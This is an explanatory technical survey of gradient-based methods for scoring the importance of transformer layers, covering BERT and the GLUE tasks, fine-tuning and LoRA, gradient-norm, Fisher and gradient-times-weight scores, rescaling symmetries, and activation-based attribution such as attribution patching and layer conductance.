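# Gradient-Based Layer Importance in Pretrained and Fine-Tuned Transformers

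## Layers, fine-tuning and the GLUE tasks

Gradient-based layer importance methods estimate how much each layer of a neural network matters to its output, or to its error on a task. They use derivatives, as training does, so they need little more computation than running the network forwards and backwards over a set of examples. Most of the work is on transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models.

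BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has 12 layers in its base version. Suppose one copy is left as released and a second is trained further on film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Which of the 12 layers matter to the second copy's classifications, and did the same layers matter before the extra training? The first copy was not trained on sentiment labels and has no output for them, so the comparison must first be defined. Few studies have computed gradient scores on the same model before and after fine-tuning. Far more have removed layers or measured how much training changed them, and neither kind of result can simply be substituted for a gradient score.

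### What a layer does

A transformer first cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which in BERT-base has 768 numbers. These vectors, one per token, are the hidden state, and they pass from one layer to the next. Each layer computes something from the hidden state and adds the result to it:

h_l = h_(l-1) + f_l(h_(l-1))

Here h_l is the hidden state after layer l, and f_l is the function that layer computes. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the running sum as a residual stream, which each part of the model reads from and adds to. Within f_l, an attention part first moves information between tokens and adds its output to the stream, and a feed-forward part then processes each token separately and adds its own output. Some papers call each of these parts a layer,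 but below, a layer means the whole block, attention and feed-forward together. In BERT-base, each block has about 7.1 million weights, so the 12 blocks contain roughly 85 million of the model's 110 million. Most of the rest are in the table that turns tokens into vectors.

Removing a layer is a sensible experiment because each layer adds its output to the hidden state it receives. Deleting f_l therefore lets h_(l-1) pass unchanged to the next layer. Without this additive path, the same deletion would leave the later layers with no input.

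The formula leaves out one operation, layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Its position differs between models. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, set out the two standard arrangements, which apply to the attention part and the feed-forward part alike:

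- Post-norm: new h = Norm(h + part(h))
- Pre-norm: new h = h + part(Norm(h))

BERT and RoBERTa are post-norm models. In *RoBERTa* (2019), Liu, Ott and colleagues kept BERT's architecture but changed the training recipe and the amount of data. GPT-2 and Meta's Llama models are pre-norm. OpenAI's *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) gives GPT-2's design, and *LLaMA* (2023) describes normalising the input of each part with RMSNorm, a simpler variant of layer normalisation that skips subtracting the mean. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) calls pre-norm the current standard. Gemma 2 and 3 are hybrids that normalise both the input and the output of each part, an arrangement that *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) discusses under the name Peri-LN.

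In a pre-norm model, the last hidden state is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added, with one final normalisation before the output. BERT rescales the whole vector, including earlier contributions, after every addition, so the sum holds only approximately. The placement of the normalisation also changes the size of the gradients that reach each layer, which is one reason profiles from BERT and Llama are hard to compare.

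### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the task head

In pretraining, a model learns from unlabelled text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained BERT on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, using two tasks. For the first, they picked 15% of the tokens in each passage at random, hid most of them, and trained the model to recover the originals from the words on both sides. For the second, they trained it to predict whether one sentence followed another in the source text. RoBERTa dropped the second task. GPT-2 and Llama learn to predict the next token from only the preceding ones.

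Pretraining alone does not produce a sentiment classifier. During pretraining, BERT's main output module maps a hidden state to scores over a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, whereas a sentiment task needs two scores. Devlin and colleagues therefore added a task head, a new matrix with one row per label and 768 columns, which they applied to the final hidden state of a marker token at the front of every input. For two labels, the head has 1,536 weights, compared with 110 million in the rest of the model, and they start as random numbers. Devlin and colleagues also note that the marker token's hidden state is not a meaningful summary of the sentence before fine-tuning. A gradient that passes through an untrained head partly reflects the head's random weights, which is a problem for any comparison of the model before and after fine-tuning. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*,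 avoided this problem by using only training objectives that need the pretrained head or no head, which meant leaving out ordinary classification.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the pretrained model, along with the head. Devlin and colleagues trained for three epochs on each task, with batches of 32 examples and a small learning rate chosen separately for each task. Each task gets its own copy of the model, fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. With the larger, 24-layer BERT, training sometimes failed on small datasets, so they ran it several times with different data orders and randomly initialized heads and kept the best run. Layer scores computed on one fine-tuned copy may therefore partly reflect that run rather than the task.

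LoRA (low-rank adaptation) changes far fewer numbers. Hu, Shen and colleagues, who introduced it in 2021, froze each pretrained weight matrix W_0 and trained a correction beside it, so that the model computes with

W = W_0 + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. The product has the same shape as W_0 but many fewer free numbers. For a 768-by-768 matrix, W_0 has 589,824 entries; with an inner width of 8, B and A together have 12,288. Two such corrections in each of 12 layers come to about 295,000 weights, which is the 0.3 million that Hu and colleagues trained in RoBERTa-base, where full fine-tuning trains 125 million. B starts at zero, so before the first step the adapted model behaves exactly like the pretrained one. LoRA also makes it cheap to treat layers differently, since a layer without a correction simply stays as it was.

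### The GLUE tasks

Much of the research on BERT's layers uses GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation. In *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled nine tasks from existing English datasets, hoping to favor models that share information across tasks. The training sizes below come from TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, and the scores are the test results Devlin and colleagues reported for BERT-base.

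| Task | What the model must decide | Training examples | BERT-base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Is this film-review sentence positive or negative? | 67,349 | 93.5 (accuracy) |
| CoLA | Is this sentence acceptable English? | 8,551 | 52.1 (Matthews correlation) |
| MNLI | Does the first sentence entail the second, contradict it, or neither? | 392,702 | 84.6 (accuracy) |
| QNLI | Does this sentence contain the answer to this question? | 104,743 | 90.5 (accuracy) |
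| QQP | Do these two Quora questions mean the same? | 363,846 | 71.2 (F1) |
| MRPC | Do these two news sentences mean the same? | 3,668 | 88.9 (F1) |
| RTE | Does the first text entail the second? | 2,490 | 66.4 (accuracy) |
| STS-B | How similar are these two sentences, from 0 to 5? | 5,749 | 85.8 (rank correlation) |
| WNLI | Does the sentence still follow once a noun replaces its pronoun? | 635 | not reported |

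The scores are on different scales. F1 accounts for both missed positives and false positives. The Matthews correlation is zero for uninformed guessing, so CoLA's 52.1 is better than it looks beside the accuracies. STS-B is the only task whose head outputs a number instead of choosing a label.

The column of training sizes matters most for layer scores. With three passes over the data in batches of 32, fine-tuning takes about 36,800 weight updates on MNLI and 234 on RTE. Two fine-tuned copies of BERT can therefore differ because of their tasks or because one had more than 150 times as much training. The evaluation sets also vary in size. RTE's validation set has 277 pairs, so each pair accounts for 0.36 points of accuracy, and if removing a layer lowers accuracy by one point, it has changed the answer on about three pairs.

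WNLI is flawed because its validation set shares sentences with its training set but pairs them with the opposite label, so a model that memorises the training data gets those examples wrong. Devlin and colleagues left it out of their GLUE average, and studies that report results on "the GLUE tasks" often cover only the other eight.

Leading systems matched or passed the estimated human scores on GLUE within roughly two years of its release (*Stochastic CHAOS*, 2026), and the benchmark long ago stopped being a useful measure of the best language models. Researchers still use it to test small ones. *NeoBERT* (2025) acknowledges that GLUE's limitations have long been known, but reports results on it to allow comparison with older encoders (models that, like BERT, read a whole text at once). In November 2026, *ModernELECTRA* (2026) used it to rank compact encoders, including a 31-million-parameter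 model that averaged 86.0, compared with 79.0 for a BERT of similar size. The 2026 leaderboard of BabyLM, a contest for models trained on little text, includes a score built from GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports 62.55 on that measure with only 12 million parameters.

BERT has remained in use for a similar reason. *LIG* (2026), which applies a computationally intensive gradient method at several points inside every layer, tests only BERT-base because that model is small and widely used. As a result, much of what researchers know about layer scores comes from post-norm models of about 100 million parameters, and it may not hold for a pre-norm model a hundred times larger.

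### Gradient, ablation and rank correlation

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. The gradient lists the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased very slightly. Backpropagation computes all these derivatives in one pass, from the loss through the task head and then from layer 12 down to layer 1. A single BERT layer has about seven million of them, which a layer score must combine into one number. Researchers also take derivatives with respect to activations, the values the network computes for a particular input, and this changes what the score means.

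Ablation is a cruder and more direct method, which removes or bypasses a component and measures the effect. In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) score a layer by subtracting the intact model's loss from the loss with the layer bypassed. If bypassing a layer raises the loss from 0.30 to 0.95, the layer scores 0.65. Each layer needs a separate evaluation, which takes little compute for 12 layers but more for thousands of components.

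A layer's contribution can be scaled by a factor that is normally 1. The derivative is the slope of the loss at 1, while ablation sets the factor to 0 and measures the total change in loss. The slope would predict the ablation result exactly if the loss were linear between those settings, but this is not guaranteed in a deep network. A layer that the model needs can still have a slope near zero, because training has settled its contribution at a good value.

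Scores listed from the first layer to the last form a depth profile. The term covers more than gradients: Billa's profiles record how far fine-tuning moved the hidden state at seven depths, which is an amount of change and not a gradient score. To compare two profiles, researchers usually discard the raw values, whose units rarely match, and compare the order of the layers. Spearman's rank correlation does this. Rank the layers under each profile, let d be the difference between a layer's two ranks, and with n layers and no ties compute

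ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's ρ is 1 when two rankings are identical and -1 when one reverses the other. With 12 layers, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers ρ from 1 to 0.99, while swapping only the top-ranked and bottom-ranked layers lowers it to 0.15. Because 12 is a small number for this kind of statistic, two random orderings give a ρ of at least 0.59 or at most -0.59 about one time in twenty.

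### What people use layer scores for

The oldest practical motive for scoring layers is to make a model smaller. *GradMAP* (2026), which scores layers with a gradient metric, describes the usual procedure: researchers score every layer on a modest calibration dataset, delete the lowest-scoring ones, and fine-tune the rest if accuracy has dropped. They judge the scores by whether the shortened model still works.

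Other researchers study which layers to train. *Aletheia* (2026) runs a quick gradient probe before training and attaches LoRA only to the layers it selects. *GRASS* (2026) averages the size of each layer's gradient over successive training steps, so the selection can change during training. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) instead chooses layers by how similar their representations are. It reports that tuning half the layers matches tuning them all, and that this makes fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 about 1.25 times as fast. Part of the possible saving depends on where the chosen layers are, because backpropagation can stop at the lowest layer that needs an update.

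Abbes and colleagues point out that pruning depends on how much the model relies on what a layer already does, while selective tuning depends on where the model learns something new. A single list of "important" layers may therefore be useful for one and misleading for the other.

The last use is explanation, which *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) names as the main purpose of its score, with pruning as a further application. Explanation is the most demanding use because the score must be right about why a layer matters, for example to support a claim that layer 9 of BERT is where a sentence becomes "positive". For pruning, the score only has to identify layers that the model can do without.

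## Scores computed from gradients on a layer's weights

Researchers usually combine the derivatives for a layer's weights into one of three scores: the gradient norm, the Fisher score, or gradient times weight. Each score comes from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives at that point, and each estimates the effect of a different change to the layer.

Let θ_l be the weights of layer l, g_l the gradient of the loss L with respect to them, and δ a small change to them while every other layer stays fixed. To first order,

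L(θ_l + δ) ≈ L(θ_l) + g_l · δ

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products.

### Gradient norm

The gradient norm is the length of g_l:

‖g_l‖ = √(Σ g_i²)

Of all changes δ with a small length ε, the one along g_l raises the loss most, by about ε‖g_l‖. The norm therefore measures how sensitive the loss is to the most harmful small change of a fixed length. A gradient-descent step with learning rate η moves the weights in the opposite direction, δ = −ηg_l, and lowers the loss by about η‖g_l‖². Training a layer with a large norm thus gives a large immediate drop in loss, so the norm is a natural choice for selecting layers to tune. It is a poor measure of what a trained layer already contributes, because the gradient can be near zero for a layer the model depends on.

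A score also depends on whether gradients are averaged before or after taking the norm. If a weight's derivative is 3 on one example and −3 on another, the norm of the average is 0, while the average of the norms is 3. *Aletheia* adds up the gradient norms from five batches. Gradients cancel more within a larger batch, so its scores depend partly on the batch size.

### Fisher score

The Fisher score is an average squared gradient, but of the log-probability that the model gives to a label:

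F_l = average of ‖∇_l log p(y|x)‖²

Here ∇_l is the gradient with respect to layer l's weights, x runs over the inputs, and y is a label sampled from the model's predictions p(y|x). Some papers also divide the score by the number of weights in the layer.

This score concerns the output distribution, not the loss. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Between the model's predictions before and after a change δ, it is zero when δ is zero and can never be negative, so it has a minimum there and its first-order term vanishes. The leading term is quadratic:

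KL ≈ ½ δᵀ F δ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which averages the products of pairs of derivatives. If δ is random noise with independent entries of variance σ², the cross terms average to zero and the expected divergence is ½σ²F_l. The Fisher score estimates how much slight random noise in a layer's weights would change the model's predictions, whether or not those predictions are correct.

Many studies use the dataset's labels instead of sampled ones, which gives the "empirical Fisher". The difference is easy to see with two labels. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives a sentence a 0.9 probability of being positive. The gradient of the log-probability is then the same vector for both labels, apart from a multiplier of 0.1 for "positive" and −0.9 for "negative". With labels drawn from the model, the average squared multiplier is

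0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09

The empirical version uses 0.01 if the dataset's label is "positive" and 0.81 if it is "negative", so its score is nine times too small where this model is right and nine times too large where it is wrong. On a single sentence, the multiplier is the same for every layer and cannot change their order. Over a whole dataset, however, the profile gives much more weight to the sentences that the model misclassifies. This complicates Fisher rankings on GLUE, where BERT-base misclassifies about a third of RTE examples but only one in fifteen SST-2 sentences.

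Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, showed that the empirical Fisher does not generally capture second-order information, and argued that the conditions under which it approaches the true Fisher are unlikely to hold in practice. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) likewise calls the empirical Fisher considerably less useful as a measure of curvature. Both works concern optimisation, and the empirical score is still the mean squared gradient of individual examples' losses. But it does not measure how noise affects the predictions, so a paper that reports "Fisher" scores should specify where its labels came from.

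### Gradient times weight

Gradient times weight comes from the first expansion, with δ = −θ_l, the change that sets all of the layer's weights to zero:

L(0) − L(θ_l) ≈ −g_l · θ_l

The product g_l · θ_l is also the derivative of the loss with respect to a common factor multiplying all the layer's weights, evaluated where that factor is 1. Some methods take the signed sum over the weights, in which positive and negative terms can cancel. Pruning methods more often add up the absolute values, Σ|g_i θ_i|.

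Of the three scores, this one comes closest to measuring the effect of ablation. In a pre-norm model, setting every weight in a layer to zero makes f_l zero, which is the same as bypassing the layer. In BERT, the normalisation's scale has to stay unchanged, because zeroing it would also erase the hidden state. But the expansion is only reliable for small changes, and zeroing a whole layer is a large change.

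### The same function with different gradients

A network with two one-weight layers shows a problem with the gradient norm. Let y = w2 · w1 · x. The weights (w1, w2) = (0.5, 4) and (2, 1) both give the same function, y = 2x. At x = 1, the derivative of y with respect to w1 is w2, and the derivative with respect to w2 is w1. Each cell below gives the value for w1 and then for w2.

| Weights | Output | Gradient | Squared gradient | Gradient times weight | Gradient divided by weight |
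|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 4 | 2 | 4, 0.5 | 16, 0.25 | 2, 2 | 8, 0.125 |
| 2, 1 | 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 4 | 2, 2 | 0.5, 2 |

By gradient norm, layer 1 is eight times as important as layer 2 in one version and half as important in the other. The Fisher score squares the gradient, which widens this difference. The derivatives are correct, but they describe a step of fixed absolute size, and a step of 0.01 is 2% of a weight of 0.5 but 0.25% of a weight of 4.

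Gradient times weight is 2 for both layers in both versions. In this network the estimate is also exact, since setting either weight to zero changes the output from 2 to 0. The equal scores are correct because neither layer is useful without the other.

Real transformers have the same freedom. The attention part of a layer consists of several heads (12 in BERT-base), each with its own small matrices. A head's contribution is P X W_V W_O, where X is the hidden state, P holds the attention each token pays to the others, W_V is the value matrix and W_O the output matrix. Only the product W_V W_O affects the result. Multiplying W_V and its bias by c, and dividing W_O by c, leaves every prediction unchanged, but divides the gradient on W_V by c and multiplies the gradient on W_O by c. If a and b are the squared gradient norms of the two matrices at the start, and r is the total for the rest of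 the layer, the layer's squared gradient norm becomes

r + a/c² + b·c²

A layer's gradient norm has a minimum but no maximum, since it can be made arbitrarily large without changing what the model does.

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proves that rescaling heads independently can produce any ranking of them by gradient norm. The argument extends to whole layers because each layer has its own heads to rescale, but Kim's experiments rank only heads. In 66 tests on attention layers of fine-tuned GLUE classifiers, Kim rescaled the heads, checked that no predicted label had changed, and compared the three top-ranked heads before and after. The median overlap was one head in three. In the most extreme pruning test, on an SST-2 classifier, Kim removed 22 heads from each version, four of which differed. One pruned model was 94.84% accurate and the other 50.92%, close to chance.

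Kim imposed those rescalings deliberately, and ordinary models are more balanced. In the eight public checkpoints that Kim measured, balancing the norms of the paired matrices takes factors between 0.837 and 1.077, which would change a matrix's gradient norm by at most about 20%. A change of that size could reorder layers with similar scores, but not layers whose scores differ tenfold. Larger rescalings occur when some tools that compress models for deployment shift scale from one matrix to its partner. A pretrained model and its fine-tuned copy are less exposed to the problem than two models from different laboratories, because they start from identical weights.

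Other parts of the transformer allow similar changes. The query and key matrices, which determine the attention pattern, also act only through their product. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) lists the pairs that permit exact rescaling, including two matrices in the SwiGLU feed-forward part of Llama models. BERT's feed-forward part does not permit it, because the output of its GELU activation function does not scale in proportion to the input. Earlier, *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) used such a rescaling in ReLU networks to show that several measures of a minimum's flatness can change while the function stays the same.

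LoRA's two matrices, B and A, form another such pair. Because B starts at zero, the gradient on A is exactly zero before the first training step, and the gradient on B depends on the size of A's random entries. This makes gradient norms on LoRA weights awkward for comparing layers, at least early in training.

Gradient times weight does not change under any of these rescalings. However, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes how the factor c in the value–output pair can be any invertible matrix, which mixes the entries of W_V instead of only scaling them. This mixing preserves the signed sum but generally changes the sum of absolute values. A stable score can also lead to a poor pruning decision. Kim found that balancing the matrices before measuring the gradients led to the same pruning decision for both versions of a model, but that this decision could still damage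 accuracy.

### Dividing by the size of a layer

Large layers tend to have large gradient norms because they have more weights. If every weight has a derivative of about the same size, the norm grows with the square root of the number of weights. For example, a layer with four weights, each with a derivative of 1, has a gradient norm of 2, while a layer with a single weight whose derivative is 1.5 has a norm of 1.5. Dividing each norm by the square root of the layer's number of weights gives 1 and 1.5, which reverses the ranking.

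This correction cannot reorder the 12 layers of BERT-base, which all have the same number of weights. It can change the ranking when a profile includes the vocabulary table or the task head, or when a model's layers differ in size. Dividing by the norm of the weights can reorder even equally large layers, because their weights can have quite different magnitudes.

*How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (Kumar, Shen and colleagues, 2022) plots all three versions for image models. Kumar and colleagues attached a new random head to each pretrained network and averaged each layer's gradient norm over batches of training data before making any update. In a ResNet-50 that they had pretrained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the earliest layers had lower raw gradient norms than the others. Dividing the same gradient norms by the norm of the weights moved these layers to the middle of the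 range, and dividing by the square root of the number of weights moved them to the top, at two to three times the level of the rest. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, so this result doesn't show where BERT's gradients are large, but it does show that the choice of denominator alone can move a layer from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

Kumar and colleagues explain what each of the three versions is for. The raw norm is proportional to how far the first SGD step moves a layer. Dividing it by the weight norm expresses that movement relative to the layer's current weights. Dividing it by the square root of the number of weights in the layer compares the SGD step with a step of AdamW, the optimiser most people now use. AdamW begins by changing every weight by about the same amount, so the distance it moves the layer in its first step is roughly that square root.

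*Parameter Importance is Not Static* (2026) presents a method for protecting important weights from being overwritten during fine-tuning. It finds that a single ranking across the whole model would concentrate the protection in the layers with the largest gradients, so the method rescales the scores within each layer to run from 0 to 1. This suits the method's purpose but erases most of the difference between layers, so a depth profile of the rescaled scores would mean very little.

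### Choosing which layers to train

Several recent tuning methods use a gradient score to allocate their training budget across layers. Comparing them with a method that ignores gradients and treats all layers alike shows whether the score helps. The papers on three of these methods report this comparison, each on three language models.

| Method | Layer score | Uniform alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
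| *GRASS* | Gradient norm over root of weight count, averaged over steps | LISA, which samples every layer with equal probability | 0.6 to 4.2 points of accuracy |
| *GEM* | Norm of gradient-to-weight ratios, multiplied by their entropy | The same number of trainable weights in every layer | 1.1 to 4.2 points |
| IR-Tuning | Gradient norm | Four random layers | 0.3 to 16.7 points of F1 |

*GRASS* justifies its score with the first-order expansion above, in which a larger gradient on a layer means that updating the layer can reduce the loss more. The method first collects gradients for 150 steps without changing any weights. It then turns the scores into probabilities, samples two layers to train for the next 25 steps, updates only their scores, and samples again. In every model it tests, the layers are the same size, so dividing by the number of weights does not change their ranking.

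The 4.38-point improvement in the abstract of *GRASS* is relative to LoRA. Over LISA, which samples layers uniformly, the largest gain is 4.2 points, on arithmetic problems with Gemma-2B, and the smallest is 0.6, with TinyLlama. LISA also ran with different settings, drawing new layers every 10 steps and using a higher learning rate on the arithmetic problems. With Llama 2 7B, *GRASS* beat LISA by 3.0 points when it drew new layers every 25 steps, but by only about 0.6 when it drew them every 10 steps, as LISA did. Much of the 3.0-point gain may therefore have come from drawing new layers less often.

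A variant of *GRASS* is a more direct test of depth profiles, because it keeps the scores from the first 150 steps throughout training and so chooses layers from a single gradient profile of the pretrained model. On the arithmetic problems, this variant scored 2.9 points below LISA, which picks layers at random, with TinyLlama, 2.5 points above it with Gemma-2B, and level with it on Llama 2. On average, choosing layers from a profile taken once, before training, was no better than choosing them at random. *GRASS* describes its score as "not a complete or causal measure of layer importance".

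Kang, Avestimehr and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, start from a different rationale. They argue that what matters is how much a weight changes relative to its pretrained value, so that a gradient of a given size counts for more on a small weight. For each weight they compute

ρ_i = |g_i / w_i|

and score a layer by the norm of these ratios multiplied by their entropy. Entropy is zero when one weight has the whole signal, and reaches log N when the signal is spread evenly over N weights. The reasoning is that a layer with a concentrated signal needs only a few trainable weights, while one with a diffuse signal needs many. *GEM* then trains 0.1% of the model's weights, divides that budget among the layers in proportion to their scores, and picks the weights with the highest ratios within each layer.

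This is the cleanest of the three comparisons, because Kang and colleagues kept the rule for picking weights within a layer fixed and varied only the budget per layer. The full score beat an equal split in all six combinations of model and task. On SST-2, it gained 4.2 points with the smallest model, OPT-125M, and 1.1 with the largest, Phi-2. The norm without the entropy did less well, gaining between 0.7 and 1.8 points in five cases and losing 0.7 in the sixth, SST-2 with Phi-2. Another baseline gave every layer the same budget and picked the weights with the largest raw gradients. With all three models, it did worse on average over seven tasks than picking weights at random.

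Kang and colleagues call the gradient-to-weight ratio scale-invariant, but it is not invariant to the rescaling in the two-layer example. Multiplying a weight by c there divides its gradient by c and therefore its ratio by c². In the last column of that example's table, layer 1's score goes from 64 times layer 2's to a quarter of it, a larger change than for the gradient norm. The ratio also becomes very large for any weight close to zero. *GEM*'s results suggest that the ratio is useful for allocating a training budget, but they are weaker evidence that high-scoring layers matter more to the model.

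The last method in the table, IR-Tuning, is from Liu and Litman (2025), *Efficient Layer-wise LLM Fine-tuning for Revision Intention Prediction*. They classify why a writer changed a sentence, for example to improve clarity or add evidence, using only a few thousand labelled revisions. At every training step, IR-Tuning sorts the layers by gradient norm, splits the list at the point that minimizes the variance within the two groups, and trains LoRA corrections only in the group with larger norms. Liu and Litman give two reasons for using the gradient norm: layers with large gradients get large updates that reduce the loss quickly, and large gradients may carry more information about the task. The first reason assumes that layers with large gradients also change most over a whole run, which needs separate evidence.

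IR-Tuning beat training randomly chosen layers by 11.0 to 16.7 points of F1 on a corpus of school essays, but by only 0.3 to 4.2 points on a corpus of edited articles. The random baseline always trained four of the 32 layers, whereas IR-Tuning trained all the layers in its upper group, however many there were. The gains could therefore come from the number of layers trained as well as from the choice of layers. Liu and Litman also tested other scores with the same selection procedure on Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the gradient norm with the size of the weights or the similarity between the hidden states before and after each layer. The gradient norm performed best in one of the four comparisons, which covered two corpora and two performance measures.

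*Aletheia* trains the half of the layers with the largest gradient norms and compares this only with LoRA on every layer. Training time fell by 23% on average, and benchmark scores were broadly similar. When the selected half was trained longer to use up the time saved, its loss on held-out data was still higher than the baseline's in all three models tested (0.354 against 0.309 for Qwen2.5-7B). Training any half of the layers would save time, so without a run on a random half, the results can't show whether choosing layers by gradient norm helped.

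## Scores computed from gradients on a layer's activations

Gradients on activations describe what a layer does with a particular input, such as how much layer 9's output adds to the score for "positive" on one film review, whereas gradients on weights describe what would happen if the weights changed. Activation gradients also avoid the rescaling problem, because rescaling the value and output matrices leaves every hidden state unchanged.

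Let F be the output of interest, usually a logit. A logit is the raw score that an output head gives a label or token before softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

### Gradient times activation

For a vector of activations a, the score is

a · ∂F/∂a

This score is a first-order estimate of how much replacing a with zeros would reduce F. The method therefore compares a with a baseline of zero, although the baseline does not appear in the formula. One forward pass and one backward pass give the score for every activation in the model.

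There are two natural choices of a for a layer: the complete hidden state h_l that leaves it, or only the output f_l that it adds. In a pre-norm model both have the same gradient g_l, because h_l is the sum of h_(l-1) and f_l. The two scores are related by

h_l · g_l = h_(l-1) · g_l + f_l · g_l

The first term on the right comes from the hidden state before the layer ran. Only f_l · g_l comes from the layer itself, and it is the first-order approximation to ablation. BERT normalises after each addition, so its attention and feed-forward outputs each need their own gradient, taken before the normalisation.

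The whole-state version fails at the last hidden state of a pre-norm model. The final normalisation removes the scale of that state, so doubling every entry leaves F unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The slope in that direction is zero, so gradient times activation, summed over the state, is zero for every input, even though F depends only on that state.

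Gradient times activation is closely related to gradient times weight. An attention sublayer's last step is multiplication by the matrix W_O, so, ignoring biases, the signed sum of gradient times weight over W_O equals gradient times activation for the sublayer's output, summed over tokens.

### Attribution patching

A transformer rarely produces a vector of zeros, so zeroing an activation can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Activation patching instead replaces the activation with its value on another input. For example, one can run a model on "The keys on the cabinet" and on "The key on the cabinet", copy a layer's output from the second run into the first, and measure how much the probability of "are" falls relative to "is". The two inputs differ only in the number of the subject, so the result mainly reflects how the layer's output affects grammatical number.

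Each patch takes a separate forward pass. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, replaced these passes with a gradient estimate. With a for the activation on the original input x, and a′ for its value on the other input, the estimated change in F is

(a′ − a) · ∂F/∂a

where the gradient comes from the run on x. Setting a′ to zero gives gradient times activation with the sign reversed. The patch can also go the other way, from the original run into the altered one, in which case the gradient comes from the altered run.

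The gradient estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all activations in the model. Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, so the total is about four. Patching every attention head of GPT-2 XL at each of 100 token positions would take 120,000 forward passes, which makes the gradient estimate about 30,000 times faster. But directly patching the 12 layers of BERT-base takes only 14 forward passes per pair of inputs, one for each layer and two to record the unpatched runs.

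Scores within a layer add up, so an attention sublayer's score is the sum of its heads' scores. Scores from different layers can't be added this way because later layers process the output of earlier ones. Nanda also found that the estimate was poor for the whole hidden state and the first feed-forward sublayer of GPT-2 small, but good for most other layer outputs.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the method to edges, the direct connections from one component's output to another's input. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

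(z′_u − z_u) · ∂F/∂(input of v)

where z_u is u's output on the original input and z′_u its output on the other one. The input of v is the sum of everything that earlier components have written to the residual stream. A small change along one edge therefore has the same effect as an equal change to the whole input, and one gradient at v serves all the edges that end there. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges by the count of Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, and edge attribution patching scores them all in the same two forward passes and one backward pass.

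Edge scores can be combined into a layer score with or without their signs. By the chain rule, the signed scores of all the edges leaving a component add up to that component's attribution patching score. *Beyond Patching* (2026) instead describes summing the absolute scores of every edge that touches a component. This ranks a component high if its edges have large but opposite effects, even if its overall effect on F is close to zero.

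### Integrated gradients and conductance

The scores so far use the gradient at a single point. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced for scoring inputs, averages it along a path. Let x be the input, x′ a baseline input, and α a number that runs from 0 to 1. The score of input entry i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

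The integral is the average gradient along the straight line from x′ to x. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the scores of all the entries add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. They advise choosing a baseline x′ for which the model's score F(x′) is near zero. For text, they use all-zero token embeddings, although no real text produces such an input.

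In practice, a sum over m points approximates the integral, and each point requires a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the exact value, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. By completeness, the scores should add up to roughly F(x) − F(x′). If they do not, the sum needs more points.

Layer conductance extends the method to units inside the network. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, defined the conductance of a hidden unit y as the part of the integrated gradients that flows through it:

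Cond_y = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(∂y/∂x_i) dα

The baseline is still an input, and the same one serves every layer. This form requires the derivative of each hidden unit with respect to every input entry. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that it scaled poorly, and limited one of their experiments to 100 images for that reason. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the sum over inputs collapses under the chain rule:

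Cond_y = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(dy/dα) dα

To compute this, one records the unit's value at each point on the path, multiplies the gradient there by the change in the unit's value since the previous point, and adds up the products. A single set of passes gives these numbers for every layer.

The factor dy/dα is essential. Dhamdhere and colleagues compare conductance with internal influence, a score that averages the gradient but omits this factor. Suppose a hidden unit computes y = −x and the output is y. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. The unit's conductance is −1, but its internal influence is +1, which has the wrong sign.

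| Score | Baseline | Passes per example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | Zero activation | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Attribution patching, for components or edges | The activation on another input | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients | A chosen input, often zero embeddings | m forward, m backward |
| Layer conductance | A chosen input, the same for every layer | m + 1 forward, m backward |

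### Why signed conductance is the same at every depth

The conductances of all the units in a layer always add up to the same total, whichever layer is chosen, so these totals can't be used to rank layers by importance.

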